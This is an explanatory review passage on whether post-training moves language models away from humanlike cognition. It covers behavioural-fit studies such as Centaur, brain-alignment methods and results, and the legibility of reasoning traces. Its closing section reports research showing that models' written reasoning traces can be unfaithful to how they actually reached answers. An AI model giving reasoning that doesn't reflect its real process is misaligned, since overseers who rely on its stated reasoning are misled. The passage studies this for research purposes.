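Suppose the model gave a participant's three key presses probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The negative logarithms are 0.22, 0.51 and 1.20, and their average is about 0.65. Guessing between two keys would score ln 2, or about 0.69, so this model is only slightly better than chance.

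The transcript includes the participant's earlier responses, so the model can use them to predict later ones. For example, someone who has just rejected several real words may well reject the next one too. The score therefore depends partly on how well the model adapts to each participant during the session.

### Psych-101 and Centaur

Psych-101 is a collection of such transcripts from 160 experiments, with 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices. The experiments' topics include gambling, memory, planning and learning to sort objects into categories. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published in *Nature* in 2025, introduced both Psych-101 and Centaur. Centaur is Llama 3.1 70B with a small set of added weights, equal to 0.15% of the model's own. Training changed only the added weights, and its only objective was to predict participants' responses.

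Centaur was trained on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested on data from the rest. It was also tested on experiments that differed from those in the training data. The table compares its negative log-likelihood with that of Llama and of models that psychologists developed for particular tasks.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
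| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from training | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

In the first row, Centaur gave people's responses a geometric mean probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama. It also predicted people's responses better than the specialised model in all but one experiment. Versions of Llama that other developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions or reason did no better than the original, so the improvement came from training on human responses in particular.

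### Whether Centaur explains anything

Critics have mostly questioned what Centaur's predictions reveal about the mind. In *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argue that nobody had tested the model severely, that it lacks the basic limits of human cognition, and that predicting behaviour successfully doesn't explain it. Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025) describes two of their tests. Centaur recalled up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven, and it could be prompted to give reaction times of 1 millisecond. Bowers compares Centaur and the mind to a digital and an analogue clock, which can show the same time but work very differently inside.

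The digit test has the same weakness as the n-back task, since the digits remain in the text the model reads. But this also supports the critics' point, because Centaur can predict people's choices in 160 experiments without the memory limits that affect how people solve problems.

Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that Centaur leads away from a unified theory of cognition and towards a model of behaviour without cognition. Pirolli also notes that an early version of the Centaur paper claimed the first unified model of human cognition, and that the authors softened that claim for publication. Marcel Binz, the lead author, told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur doesn't yet provide a new theory, "at least not out of the box". He hopes it can serve as a benchmark for new theories.

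The *Nature* paper includes an example of how this could work. Participants chose between two products, each with positive or negative ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. A version of DeepSeek-R1 generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and let the most reliable expert break ties. This rule fitted people's choices better than three existing theories but worse than Centaur. The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule didn't. In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings but the support of a more reliable expert, so the researchers replaced the strict tie-break with a weighted mix of the two considerations. The new rule fitted the choices as well as Centaur did, and a person can read and understand it.

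*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* raises another criticism that matters more for measuring drift. Centaur may predict the next choice from the previous choices and largely ignore the task. If someone has pressed the left key five times in a row, "left" is a good guess in almost any experiment. If behavioural fit depended mainly on such patterns, a change in fit after post-training would be weak evidence of a change in problem solving.

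Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested this with smaller models trained on Psych-101 in much the same way as Centaur. They removed parts of the transcripts in 27 experiments and calculated how much of each model's advantage over chance remained:

*R* = (ln *k* − NLL after removal) / (ln *k* − NLL before removal)

Here NLL is the negative log-likelihood and *k* is the number of possible responses. With two options, a model whose NLL rose from 0.50 to 0.53 would keep 84% of its advantage over chance. Oh and Gobet found the same average when they removed the instructions. When they also replaced what participants saw and the feedback they received with vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points", the models did worse than chance, with an *R* of −0.12. With little left but the participant's choices, *R* was −0.26.

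The models clearly use more than the sequence of choices, but the test probably overstates how much more. A model that only lacked information could have guessed at chance level, so scores below chance mean the models were confidently wrong, perhaps because the altered transcripts looked so unlike those they had trained on. A model trained on the choices alone might predict them considerably better.

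Oh and Gobet also found that model size hardly matters for experiments like those in the training data. A model with 0.6 billion parameters could match their reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur if it had enough new trainable weights. But larger models had a clear advantage on 18 unfamiliar experiments. Oh and Gobet don't regard any of these models as theories of cognition, and propose using them only to estimate noise ceilings for the kinds of experiment that the models have trained on.

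Predicting a person's next response is also easier than simulating a whole session, in which the model must build on its own earlier responses. Centaur's developers simulated whole sessions in three experiments. In one, which involved choosing between two slot machines, Centaur earned about as much as people did (54.1 points versus 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. But Musslick (2025) concludes that Centaur can't yet reliably simulate participants, which would require reproducing established effects across many tasks.

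### The loss of fit after post-training

Binz and colleagues used the same scoring method to compare base models with their post-trained versions. They asked researchers on social media to contribute data. The resulting collection, Psych-201, has 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 participants. It is about 3.5 times as large as Psych-101 and includes more studies of children and of people outside Western countries. Many transcripts come with the participant's age, nationality or questionnaire answers.

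The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. For each experiment, Binz and colleagues expressed the difference between a base model and its post-trained version as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. They then averaged *d* across experiments. Positive values in the table mean the post-trained model predicted people's responses less well than its base model.

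| Post-trained models compared with their base models | Average loss of fit (*d*) |
|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned models | 0.11 |
| Reasoning models | 0.14 |
| Vision models | 0.07 |
| Qwen2, instruction-tuned | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5, instruction-tuned | 0.04 |
| Qwen3, instruction-tuned | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5, instruction-tuned | 0.16 |

The base model predicted people's responses better than its post-trained counterpart in almost every direct comparison, and this gap appeared in every type of experiment. Changing the prompt format didn't remove the gap, and the post-trained models' greater certainty doesn't seem to be its only cause.

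Qwen's base models got better at predicting people's responses from one generation to the next, while the gap between them and their instruction-tuned versions widened. The gap would have widened even if the instruction-tuned versions had stayed the same, so it doesn't necessarily mean that newer ones predict responses worse than older ones did.

The largest losses were in psycholinguistics and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models do especially well in psycholinguistics because they are models of human language, and that post-training gives them a different objective. The loss in reasoning is more relevant to problem solving, but the category is broad and includes logic problems, causal learning and spotting phishing emails.

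Post-training can also make a model more humanlike on this measure, depending on what the training rewards. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on tasks from Psych-201 that were new to it, and it predicted people's responses better than its base model by 0.28, with a standard error of 0.10.

### How large the loss is

By the usual convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, so all the average losses are small. If the scores followed a normal distribution, a *d* of 0.14 would mean that a random score from the base model would be better than a random score from the reasoning model about 54% of the time.

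The results for Centaur allow a rough conversion from *d* to probabilities. In its test on new participants, a *d* of 0.20 corresponded to a difference of 0.14 in negative log-likelihood. In the logic experiment, a *d* of 0.23 corresponded to a difference of 0.27. If the scores in Psych-201 are about as spread out as in these two tests, a loss of *d* = 0.14 means that the reasoning model gives people's responses a probability about 9% to 15% lower than the base model does. A response the base model gave a 50% chance would get roughly 42% to 45%.

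A small *d* can still reflect a very consistent effect, because some responses are much easier to predict than others, which makes the standard deviation large. A model could predict nearly every response slightly worse and still have a *d* of only 0.1. For comparison, training on about ten million human choices gave Centaur an advantage over Llama of only *d* = 0.20 on new participants.

### What the score measures

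Binz and colleagues scored only how well models predicted the participant's response. A reasoning model normally writes a trace before it answers, but here it had to assign a probability to the next key press without writing one. The result therefore doesn't show whether the model's reasoning has become less humanlike.

Reasoning models are usually trained with supervised fine-tuning, and often with preference training, as well as reinforcement learning, so their loss (0.14) doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning alone. Subtracting the loss for instruction-tuned models (0.11) doesn't isolate that effect, because the two kinds of model may have trained on different examples from the start.

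### Persona prompts

Many researchers try to make a model's answers more humanlike by describing the person it should imitate. Binz and colleagues tested this by placing a short interview before each transcript, covering the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire results where available. The interview had almost no effect on predictions (*d* between −0.02 and 0.02). It did not help even in experiments on child development, where age is known to affect behaviour.

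One reason could be that the transcript already reveals a lot about the participant. Fifty choices between gambles show how cautious someone is, so adding their age may do little to improve a model's predictions. Researchers could check this by scoring only each participant's first response, when the transcript contains no earlier ones. Persona prompts may still help to reproduce the spread of answers in a population, as some earlier studies found, even if they don't help to predict individuals.

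### Repeated games and one-off choices

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, found that the effect of post-training depends on the situation. They compared 120 base models with post-trained versions from the same developers, using 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games. In one of these, a bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that loses value each round. The people played against language models, but nobody told them this for certain until afterwards, if at all.

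For each decision, Shapira and colleagues took the probability that a model gave to an option such as "accept" and divided it by the total probability of all allowed options. They correlated the results with what people did, and the model with the higher correlation won the comparison. They left out pairs of models in which either model gave too little probability to the allowed options, or in which both predicted people poorly.

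| Setting | Base model wins | Post-trained model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The base models did better in 213 of the 235 comparisons in the repeated games. This count overstates the independent evidence, because many of the models are closely related and Qwen models alone account for 97 of the comparisons. But the differences were often large. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the base models' median advantage in correlation was 0.36 in bargaining and 0.43 in negotiation, though only 0.11 in the matrix games. Asking the models to play a selfish, emotional, fair-minded, naive or expert character made little difference, as the base models still did better in 505 of 529 comparisons in bargaining and negotiation.

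The post-trained models were better at predicting people's responses when each decision was separate. In the one-shot matrix games, two players each chose once, and their combined choices determined what each received. In the lotteries, people chose between two gambles.

Shapira and colleagues explain the pattern by distinguishing how people should act according to a theory, called normative behaviour, from how they actually act. In their view, post-training teaches models to expect behaviour that raters would approve of. This improves predictions when people behave roughly as theory recommends and worsens them when people bluff, retaliate or return favours. In the one-shot games, people's choices correlated at 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could gain by changing only their own strategy. The post-trained models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.41 with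 this equilibrium, compared with 0.28 for the base models. The post-trained models' success in these games also makes it unlikely that post-training had simply damaged their general abilities.

The first round of the repeated games also supports this, because the players have no shared history yet. The post-trained models won more of these comparisons, by 61 to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion. Only the bargaining result clearly differs from an even split. From the second round on, the base models were far ahead in all three games.

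The results would also make sense if post-training mainly made models worse at using a person's earlier behaviour to predict what that person does next. One-shot games and lotteries have no earlier behaviour to use. To separate the two explanations, researchers could test repeated games in which people stay close to the equilibrium. If base models still predicted better, their advantage would probably come from how they use the history. Researchers could also test one-off choices in which people reliably depart from theory, such as those that produce the certainty effect. If the normative account is right, base models should do better on these.

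### Why the results on lotteries differ

The studies seem to disagree about gambles. Binz and colleagues found that post-training made models worse at predicting people's responses in every type of experiment, including risky choice, while Shapira and colleagues found that post-trained models usually predicted lottery choices better.

The use of different scores may explain part of this. For lotteries, Shapira and colleagues correlated each model's probabilities with the share of people who chose each option. A model can correlate well by getting the pattern across problems right, even if its probabilities are far too extreme. Negative log-likelihood penalises extreme probabilities heavily when people disagree. An invented example with four lotteries shows how a post-trained model could do better on one score and worse on the other.

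| | People choosing A | Post-trained model | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | 40% | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Lottery 2 | 45% | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Lottery 3 | 55% | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Lottery 4 | 60% | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Correlation with people | | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Negative log-likelihood | | 0.86 | 0.69 |

The post-trained model ranks the lotteries correctly and spaces them in the right proportions, so its correlation is perfect. But it gives a probability of only 0.10 to an option that 40% of people chose, and its negative log-likelihood is worse than the 0.69 from guessing. The base model has a better likelihood even though it barely distinguishes the lotteries.

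Shapira and colleagues also presented each lottery on its own, whereas a Psych-201 transcript usually contains many earlier choices by the same person. If base models are better at using this history, they should have an advantage in Psych-201 even on simple gambles. Researchers could test both explanations on the same data by calculating both scores for each model and comparing its predictions early and late in the session.

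However, the choice of score can't fully explain Shapira and colleagues' reversal. They used individual decisions in the first round of bargaining, as in later rounds, and the post-trained models still won more often in that first round.

### An earlier result in the opposite direction

Contreras Kallens, Kristensen-McLachlan and Christiansen (2024), in *Human feedback makes Large Language Models more human-like*, compared the original GPT-3 with an instruction-tuned version and one trained on human feedback. The version trained on human feedback gave the most humanlike answers, including the most humanlike errors. It also tended to be less certain where people disagreed more. The tasks tested subject-verb agreement, judgments of whether sentences sounded acceptable, and knowledge of everyday events.

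This is surprising because psycholinguistics was one of the areas where Binz and colleagues found the largest losses. The age of the models may partly explain the difference. GPT-3 is from 2020, and the gap Binz and colleagues measured was close to zero in Qwen2 and grew in later generations. Hagendorff and colleagues also found that human-type errors first increased and then disappeared as OpenAI's models developed. Early post-training may have brought models closer to people before more extensive post-training moved them away again.

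The original GPT-3 may also have done poorly because it didn't understand what the questions required. A Psych-201 transcript largely avoids this problem by showing a base model many examples of how the participant responded.

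## Comparing a model's internal activity with the brain

As Centaur's critics pointed out, a model can predict what people do without working the way people do. Studies of brain alignment instead compare a model's internal activity with brain recordings. Most use recordings of people reading or listening to stories, so they mainly concern language. Only a few recent studies use recordings of people solving problems.

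### From brain recordings to a score

The recordings usually come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of the brain called voxels. In one dataset that Aw, Montariol and colleagues (2024) used in *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain*, nine people read 384 sentences, each shown for four seconds. Researchers give the model the same sentences and save the activity of its units, the individual numbers that each layer computes.

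Next, researchers choose which units to compare with the brain. Many score every layer and report the best one. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, adapted a method that neuroscientists use to find the language regions in a person's brain. They selected the 128 units in each model that responded most selectively to sentences, compared with a control such as lists of non-words. Every model then contributes the same number of units, and the selection doesn't depend on the brain data.

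Researchers then use ridge regression to predict each voxel's response from the units. If *y*ᵢ is the voxel's response to sentence *i*, and *x*ᵢⱼ is the activity of unit *j* for that sentence, the regression finds the weights *w*ⱼ that minimise

Σᵢ (*y*ᵢ − Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*x*ᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ *w*ⱼ²

The first term is the prediction error. The second term penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, a regression with more units than sentences could fit the noise in the recordings perfectly and then fail on new sentences.

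Researchers fit the weights on most of the sentences, predict the responses to the rest, and correlate the predictions with the actual responses. They repeat this with different sentences held out and average the results. They then divide the average by the noise ceiling, which they often estimate by predicting one person's brain activity from other people's.

Maier and colleagues found that ceilings based on different people's brains can be too low. Some of the larger models that Aw and colleagues tested scored above the estimated ceiling, which suggests that their ceiling was too low.

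The regression tests whether a weighted sum of the model's activity can extract information that also appears in the brain, but not what the model does with that information. Two checkpoints that represent the problem similarly could get the same score even if one works backwards from the goal and the other tries every case.

### Comparing patterns of similarity

Two other methods don't fit any weights. In representational similarity analysis (RSA), researchers measure how much the brain's response differs between each pair of stimuli, do the same for the model, and correlate the two sets of differences. With 384 sentences, there are 73,536 pairs. A model scores well if sentences that produce similar activity in the brain also produce similar activity in the model.

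Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also compares how the stimuli relate to each other. Let *X* hold the model's activity and *Y* the brain's, with one row per stimulus and each column shifted to have a mean of zero. The simplest version is

CKA = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ × ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. CKA is quick to calculate and leaves no weights to overfit, but it can't ignore units that have nothing to do with the brain region in question.

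AlKhamissi and colleagues checked all three methods by giving a trained model random sequences of tokens instead of the text that participants had read. A sound measure should then give a much lower score. Ridge regression separated real from random text most clearly, followed by RSA. CKA gave both about the same score and scored untrained models above trained ones. AlKhamissi and colleagues therefore consider RSA and CKA unsuitable for existing language datasets.

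### Brain alignment during pretraining

In the same study, AlKhamissi and colleagues followed eight open base models from the Pythia family, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They scored 34 checkpoints of each, from the untrained network to the end of training at about 300 billion tokens. They used five sets of brain recordings and looked at the language network, a group of regions mainly in the left frontal and temporal lobes that respond strongly to language.

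Alignment stayed close to the untrained model's for about the first 128 million tokens. It then rose sharply, peaked at about 2 to 8 billion tokens, and levelled off or fell. The peak came within the first 3% of training in both small and large models.

Alignment with the brain's language network followed the models' knowledge of grammar more closely than their reasoning. Scores on grammar tests also levelled off early, at around 4 billion tokens, while scores on tests of world knowledge and reasoning kept rising. A model can therefore become much better at solving problems with no change in this alignment.

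Untrained models reached about half the brain score of trained ones. Even with random weights, a language model's architecture combines information from the words of a sentence and their order, which seems to be enough to predict some brain activity. A large part of a brain score may therefore not depend on training. This makes comparisons between checkpoints of one model easier to interpret than comparisons between models with different architectures.

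Up to about 2 billion tokens of training, checkpoints with higher brain alignment also matched human behaviour better, as measured by reading times. The relationship then faded, and in the larger models it reversed.

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment between Brains and AI*, also tracked Pythia models, but with CKA. They found that brain alignment rose before performance, and suggested that brain-like representations may be a necessary step towards greater ability. Across 36 language models, the correlation between alignment and a combined benchmark score was 0.89.

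This is weaker evidence than the ridge regression results. CKA failed the random-text check, although that check used different brain data. The people in this study also looked at photographs, while the language models read captions. Both studies found that alignment rises early, but later abilities may not depend on that rise. In AlKhamissi and colleagues' results, reasoning kept improving long after alignment had stopped rising.

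### Instruction tuning

Aw and colleagues used regression to compare 8 models with 17 instruction-tuned versions of them. Tuning raised alignment with the language network by 6.2% on average, ranging from 3.8% to 8.0% across brain datasets. When they tuned one LLaMA model themselves, alignment rose gradually during training. It rose less when they removed the instructions from the training examples, so the extra text doesn't explain the whole effect.

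In contrast, *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing in the human brain* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found no consistent benefit from tuning. With recordings of 50 people reading science articles, alignment increased with model size up to 65 billion parameters, but base and tuned models of the same size did equally well. The result was the same for people listening to a Chinese audiobook. When those listeners answered questions about the story, tuning slightly lowered the alignment of a small model and raised that of a large one.

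| Comparison | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Aw and colleagues, LLaMA 13B and Vicuna 13B | 0.220 | 0.229 |
| Aw and colleagues, LLaMA 33B and Vicuna 33B | 0.227 | 0.232 |
| Gao and colleagues, Llama 3 8B, answering questions | 0.219 | 0.211 |
| Gao and colleagues, Llama 3 70B, answering questions | 0.243 | 0.259 |

The two studies calculated their scores differently, so the numbers are only comparable within a row.

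Aw and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.95 between model size and brain alignment. But larger models have more units, which gives the regression more predictors. When AlKhamissi and colleagues used the same number of units from every model, size no longer reliably predicted alignment. This problem doesn't affect comparisons of a model before and after tuning, because tuning doesn't change the number of units.

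The disagreement about tuning may come from what each study measured inside the models. Aw and colleagues used layer activity, while Gao and colleagues used attention weights, which determine how much each word draws on earlier words. Tuning barely changed these weights in most of the models Gao and colleagues compared, so there was little difference for their test to detect.

Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*. They used prompts or fine-tuning to specialise models in six domains, such as numbers, space and social life. Each specialised model tended to predict activity relatively well in the brain regions associated with its own domain. This pattern appeared in all 18 combinations of model, method and dataset, and was statistically significant in 12. Yet in the largest dataset,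 specialising a LLaMA model changed its accuracy across the whole brain by only 0.1% with prompts and 1.0% with fine-tuning, and neither change was reliable.

Sourati and colleagues suggest that Gao and colleagues missed an effect of this kind by averaging over the whole brain. This can't be the full explanation, because Gao and colleagues also looked for individual areas where base and tuned models differed and found none.

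Other studies mostly suggest that instruction tuning makes a model's internal activity more similar to the brain's. *Do Large Language Models Think Like the Brain?* (2025) tested 14 open models on sentence understanding and found that instruction tuning raised their alignment with brain activity. In *Task-conditioned probing of instruction-tuned multimodal LLMs* (2025), instruction-tuned video models predicted the brain activity of people watching films about 15% better than models without instruction tuning.

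Instruction tuning therefore probably raises brain alignment a little, at least in language regions. This is compatible with Binz and colleagues' finding that post-training lowers behavioural fit, because the measures are so different. Aw and colleagues also found that tuning generally didn't improve the match with people's reading times.

### Why the language network is the wrong target

Even a large change in these scores would reveal little about problem solving, because the language network responds strongly to sentences but not to arithmetic or music. AlKhamissi and colleagues recount that people with brain damage confined to language areas can lose much of their language and still do mathematics, reason and understand what others are thinking.

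Much of the brain activity during difficult tasks occurs outside the language network, particularly in the multiple-demand network, a group of frontal and parietal regions that are active in many kinds of demanding task. If reinforcement learning changed how a model solves equations, the change might show up when the model is compared with these regions but not when it is compared with the language network.

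The task matters as much as the brain region. People do little problem solving while reading a story, so recordings of their brain activity contain little of it for a model to match. Aw and colleagues wanted recordings of people working on the same reasoning tests they gave to models, but none existed.

### Deduction problems

In *Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning*, Xiao, Du and Lin (2026) used brain recordings of ten adults judging 70 logical conclusions in a scanner. Some problems were syllogisms with invented words, such as "If all blons are pink and Ken is a blon, is Ken pink?" Others were about order, such as who is slower than whom. The researchers gave the same problems to ten instruction-tuned models, whose accuracy ranged from 71% to 97%, compared with 86% for people.

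In brain regions associated with deduction, the models reached about 76% of the noise ceiling when Xiao and colleagues analysed all the problems together, but only about 27% within either type of problem. They describe these figures as shares of the explainable variance, but they calculated them by dividing one correlation by another. Squaring the figures gives the actual shares of explainable variance, about 58% and 7%.

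The overall score is high largely because both the models and the brain respond differently to syllogisms than to problems about order. A model could therefore predict much of the brain activity from the problem type alone. Differences between problem types also raise the correlation between response time and trace length when researchers combine sums and grid puzzles. The score within each problem type is low, and it is a better measure of whether the reasoning is similar.

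Some of the drop could come from having less data, since there were about 35 problems of each type and the researchers fitted each regression on about 28 and tested it on seven. The noise ceilings within each type were no lower than the overall ceiling, so the recordings weren't less reliable.

Trained models did significantly better than untrained ones within both types, so the remaining similarity isn't just a product of the architecture. For syllogisms, the models predicted deduction regions better than language regions, so it isn't simply similarity in language either. For problems about order, they did significantly better in deduction regions than in the multiple-demand network, but the advantage over language regions was less clear.

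This study provides little evidence about the effects of post-training. Xiao and colleagues found similar trends in two base models, but their main results come from instruction-tuned models that answered without a reasoning trace. The human participants also mostly responded within one to three seconds, so the study compares quick judgments by people and models.

### Learning new games

Another dataset comes from people working on longer problems. In *Reason to Play* (2026), Botos, Kumar and colleagues compared eight reasoning models with 32 people who learned simple video games in a scanner. Nobody told the players the rules, so they had to discover which coloured squares to collect, push or avoid. The models received each screen as text.

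The models needed about as many steps as people to win a level for the first time, but they learned less from winning. On later wins at the same level, people took a median of 32 steps and the models took 45 to 88, because the models often repeated their first winning route even when they had identified a shorter one. The larger Qwen models did this less, and the DeepSeek models almost never did it.

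Botos and colleagues showed seven of the models the screens that 21 of the players had seen. In visual regions, the best models' predictions correlated with brain activity at about 0.07 to 0.10. Game-playing programs trained from scratch with reinforcement learning stayed below 0.015. Models with random weights also did much worse than trained ones.

The game-playing programs trained from scratch on the games alone, whereas a reasoning model has already trained on an enormous amount of text before reinforcement learning begins. The programs' low scores therefore aren't evidence that reinforcement learning makes a language model less brain-like. To learn what reinforcement learning adds, the researchers would have needed to test the base versions of the same reasoning models.

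The brain scores also don't measure the models' reasoning. Botos and colleagues recorded each model's activity after it had read the screen but before it wrote anything, and cleared its context between screens. Neither giving the models hints about how such games work nor keeping only the most recent 10% of observations changed the scores much. The researchers conclude that the scores reflect how the models represent the state of the game, not how they learn or plan. The model that played best also wasn't the best predictor of brain activity.

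It is hard to judge how good a correlation of 0.10 is here. What happened in the game at any given moment differed from person to person, so the researchers couldn't reliably estimate a noise ceiling by comparing people.

*Brain alignment of reasoning and action representations from vision-language and action models* (2026) used the same brain dataset with models that process images. Prompting a model to reason about the game or choose an action raised its alignment with the brain compared with no prompt. The gain was smaller in early visual areas than in regions that handle more abstract information. This fits with the other study's finding about hints, because even the shortest prompt in that study told the model that it was playing and which actions it could take.

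### Criticisms of brain scores

A good brain score may come from something much simpler than shared processing. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) argued against relying too heavily on these scores in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* One problem is that when researchers hold out sentences at random, the regression trains on some sentences from a passage and is tested on their neighbours. Neighbouring sentences share a topic, and slow changes in the recording can make the brain's responses to them similar too.

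AlKhamissi and colleagues tested how much this matters by holding out entire topics when fitting the regression. Trained models' raw scores fell by half, and untrained models' scores fell even more. The problem is therefore serious, but trained models could still predict brain activity for the held-out topics.

*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports that language models predicted brain activity in people listening to Mandarin, English and French stories. Many researchers think this happens because models and brains both predict the next word. But the layers that best predicted brain activity weren't the ones we would expect if this were the reason. Models and brains may match mainly because both represent the meanings of words, in which case the match would reveal little about whether they process words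 in the same way.

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, reached the most negative conclusion. He required model activity to predict brain recordings better than several strict controls, such as the same activity shifted in time, and to pass three further tests. None of the 146 combined results passed. But the correlation was positive in only 35 of 414 comparisons even before he applied the controls. Other studies routinely find positive correlations, so the models' activity may have been a poor predictor in this analysis. If so, the failed tests are weak evidence against studies with better predictions.

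In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) partly answer the critics. They fine-tuned small language models to predict brain activity badly while still predicting text well. As a control, they trained other copies the same way but with the order of the brain images shuffled. On more than 200 language tests, the models with reduced brain alignment did worse overall than the controls, especially on grammar and meaning. The results for GPT-2 were weaker and less consistent.

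Lowering the models' brain scores harmed their language, which suggests that the scores don't come only from slow changes in the recordings. But the experiment doesn't show that models and brains use the same procedure. Brain activity during reading depends on the text's grammar and meaning, so a model that loses the information needed to predict that activity will probably handle both less well.

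Xiao and colleagues used brain recordings to improve models. Adding the recordings to ordinary fine-tuning on deduction problems raised accuracy by an average of 2.2 percentage points across ten models. This suggests that the recordings contain information relevant to solving the problems, but a model could benefit from that information without reasoning as people do.

A higher brain score also doesn't always mean more humanlike behaviour. The vision network CORnet-S had the leading brain score, but its errors weren't more humanlike.

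### The effect of reinforcement learning

None of these studies isolates the effect of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. One of the 17 tuned models that Aw and colleagues tested had also gone through reinforcement learning from human preferences, but one model isn't enough to separate the effect of that stage from the effects of the others. Shen and colleagues found higher alignment in Tulu 3, whose training included reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, than in its Llama base model. But Tulu 3 also went through supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and the comparison relied on CKA. In the same study, a Gemma model with additional preference training scored lower than the standard version.

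The closest controlled experiment comes from *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026). Yang, Yu and colleagues scanned 102 adults on their first day of learning an artificial language, and trained tiny networks with the same two-layer design on that language. One network learned to predict the next word, another learned from labels to judge whether sentences were grammatical, and a third learned from rewards.

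The network trained on prediction best matched the brain activity the learners shared, even though the learners got feedback on their answers. The network trained on labels was more useful for forecasting which people would do well on new sentences a week later. The network trained on rewards didn't significantly help with either.

This suggests that reward alone may be a poor way to develop brain-like representations of language. But reinforcement learning in a large language model starts from representations built during pretraining and may leave most of them unchanged. The experiment also concerned grammar and used RSA.

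Researchers could test this directly with existing models. They could give the 70 deduction problems to the Olmo 3 checkpoints from just before and just after reinforcement learning, then compare how well the two checkpoints predict activity in the deduction regions within each type of problem. They would need more than ten participants, since noise could easily hide an effect as small as the 6% that Aw and colleagues found for instruction tuning.

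Researchers would also have to decide when to record the model's activity. Recording it before the model starts to write, as in the game study, would miss any change in how it reasons. If they recorded it throughout the reasoning trace, they would have to match each part of the trace to a moment in the person's thinking, and fMRI is too slow to follow individual steps. Xiao and colleagues suggest using magnetoencephalography (MEG) or electroencephalography (EEG), which record brain activity many times a second.

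## Whether people can follow the model's reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning steps in a trace, people can judge the trace's legibility, meaning how easy it is to follow. If traces become less legible during reinforcement learning, the model may be moving away from human ways of solving problems, or it may only be writing differently.

### Readable, checkable, faithful and humanlike traces

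Researchers often conflate four properties of a reasoning trace: whether its wording is readable, whether a reader can check its steps, whether it reflects the computation that produced the answer (faithfulness), and whether it describes a procedure a person would use.

Readable wording doesn't guarantee that a reader can check the reasoning. "The answer is 1,200 because the numbers work out neatly" is clear but gives a reader nothing to check. Conversely, a program can check a formal proof line by line even if almost nobody can read it.

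Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, showed that a trace can be readable and checkable without being faithful. They fine-tuned small models on questions about which events in a person's life overlapped. Each training example contained a question, a two-step trace that named the type of question and then quoted the relevant fact, and the correct answer. In one version of the training data, both steps were deliberately wrong.

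One question asked where a man worked while he was also employed at a university in 1965 and 1966. A Llama model trained on the wrong traces quoted a job he held in February 1959, then correctly named a museum where he worked from 1964 to 1975. Anyone reading this trace can see that it doesn't support the answer, so the model must have found the answer some other way.

Training on wrong traces did little harm. Qwen3-1.7B answered 64% of the questions correctly after training on wrong traces, 53% after correct ones, and 60% after none. In a larger Llama model, correct traces did slightly better than wrong ones (82% versus 79%). These models learned only by imitation, from data that taught them to ignore their own traces, so we can't infer from this result how often reasoning models ignore theirs. But the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell says in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the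 Wrong Reasons?* (2026) that reasoning models' traces also aren't necessarily faithful to what happens inside the model, even though writing them improves accuracy.

A trace can also be easy to read and still describe a procedure few people would choose. The Decoder's *New study maps how AI models think* describes a checkerboard problem that a person solved with a short argument about the colours of the squares. DeepSeek-R1's trace for the same problem was more than 7,000 tokens long. Researchers have to classify the steps in the trace to detect this kind of difference, because a legibility rating would not show it.

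### Ratings by people

Bhambri and colleagues also asked 100 people to rate traces for the same kind of question. Four groups of 25 each saw one type of trace: DeepSeek-R1's own traces, summaries of them in under 100 words, explanations written afterwards, or the correct two-step traces. GPT-4o-mini wrote the summaries and explanations. Each participant read five examples and rated their agreement with statements such as "I understood the reasoning followed by the model" from 1 to 5. They also rated how demanding and frustrating the task was.

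| | R1's traces | Summaries | Explanations | Two-step traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the reasoning | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
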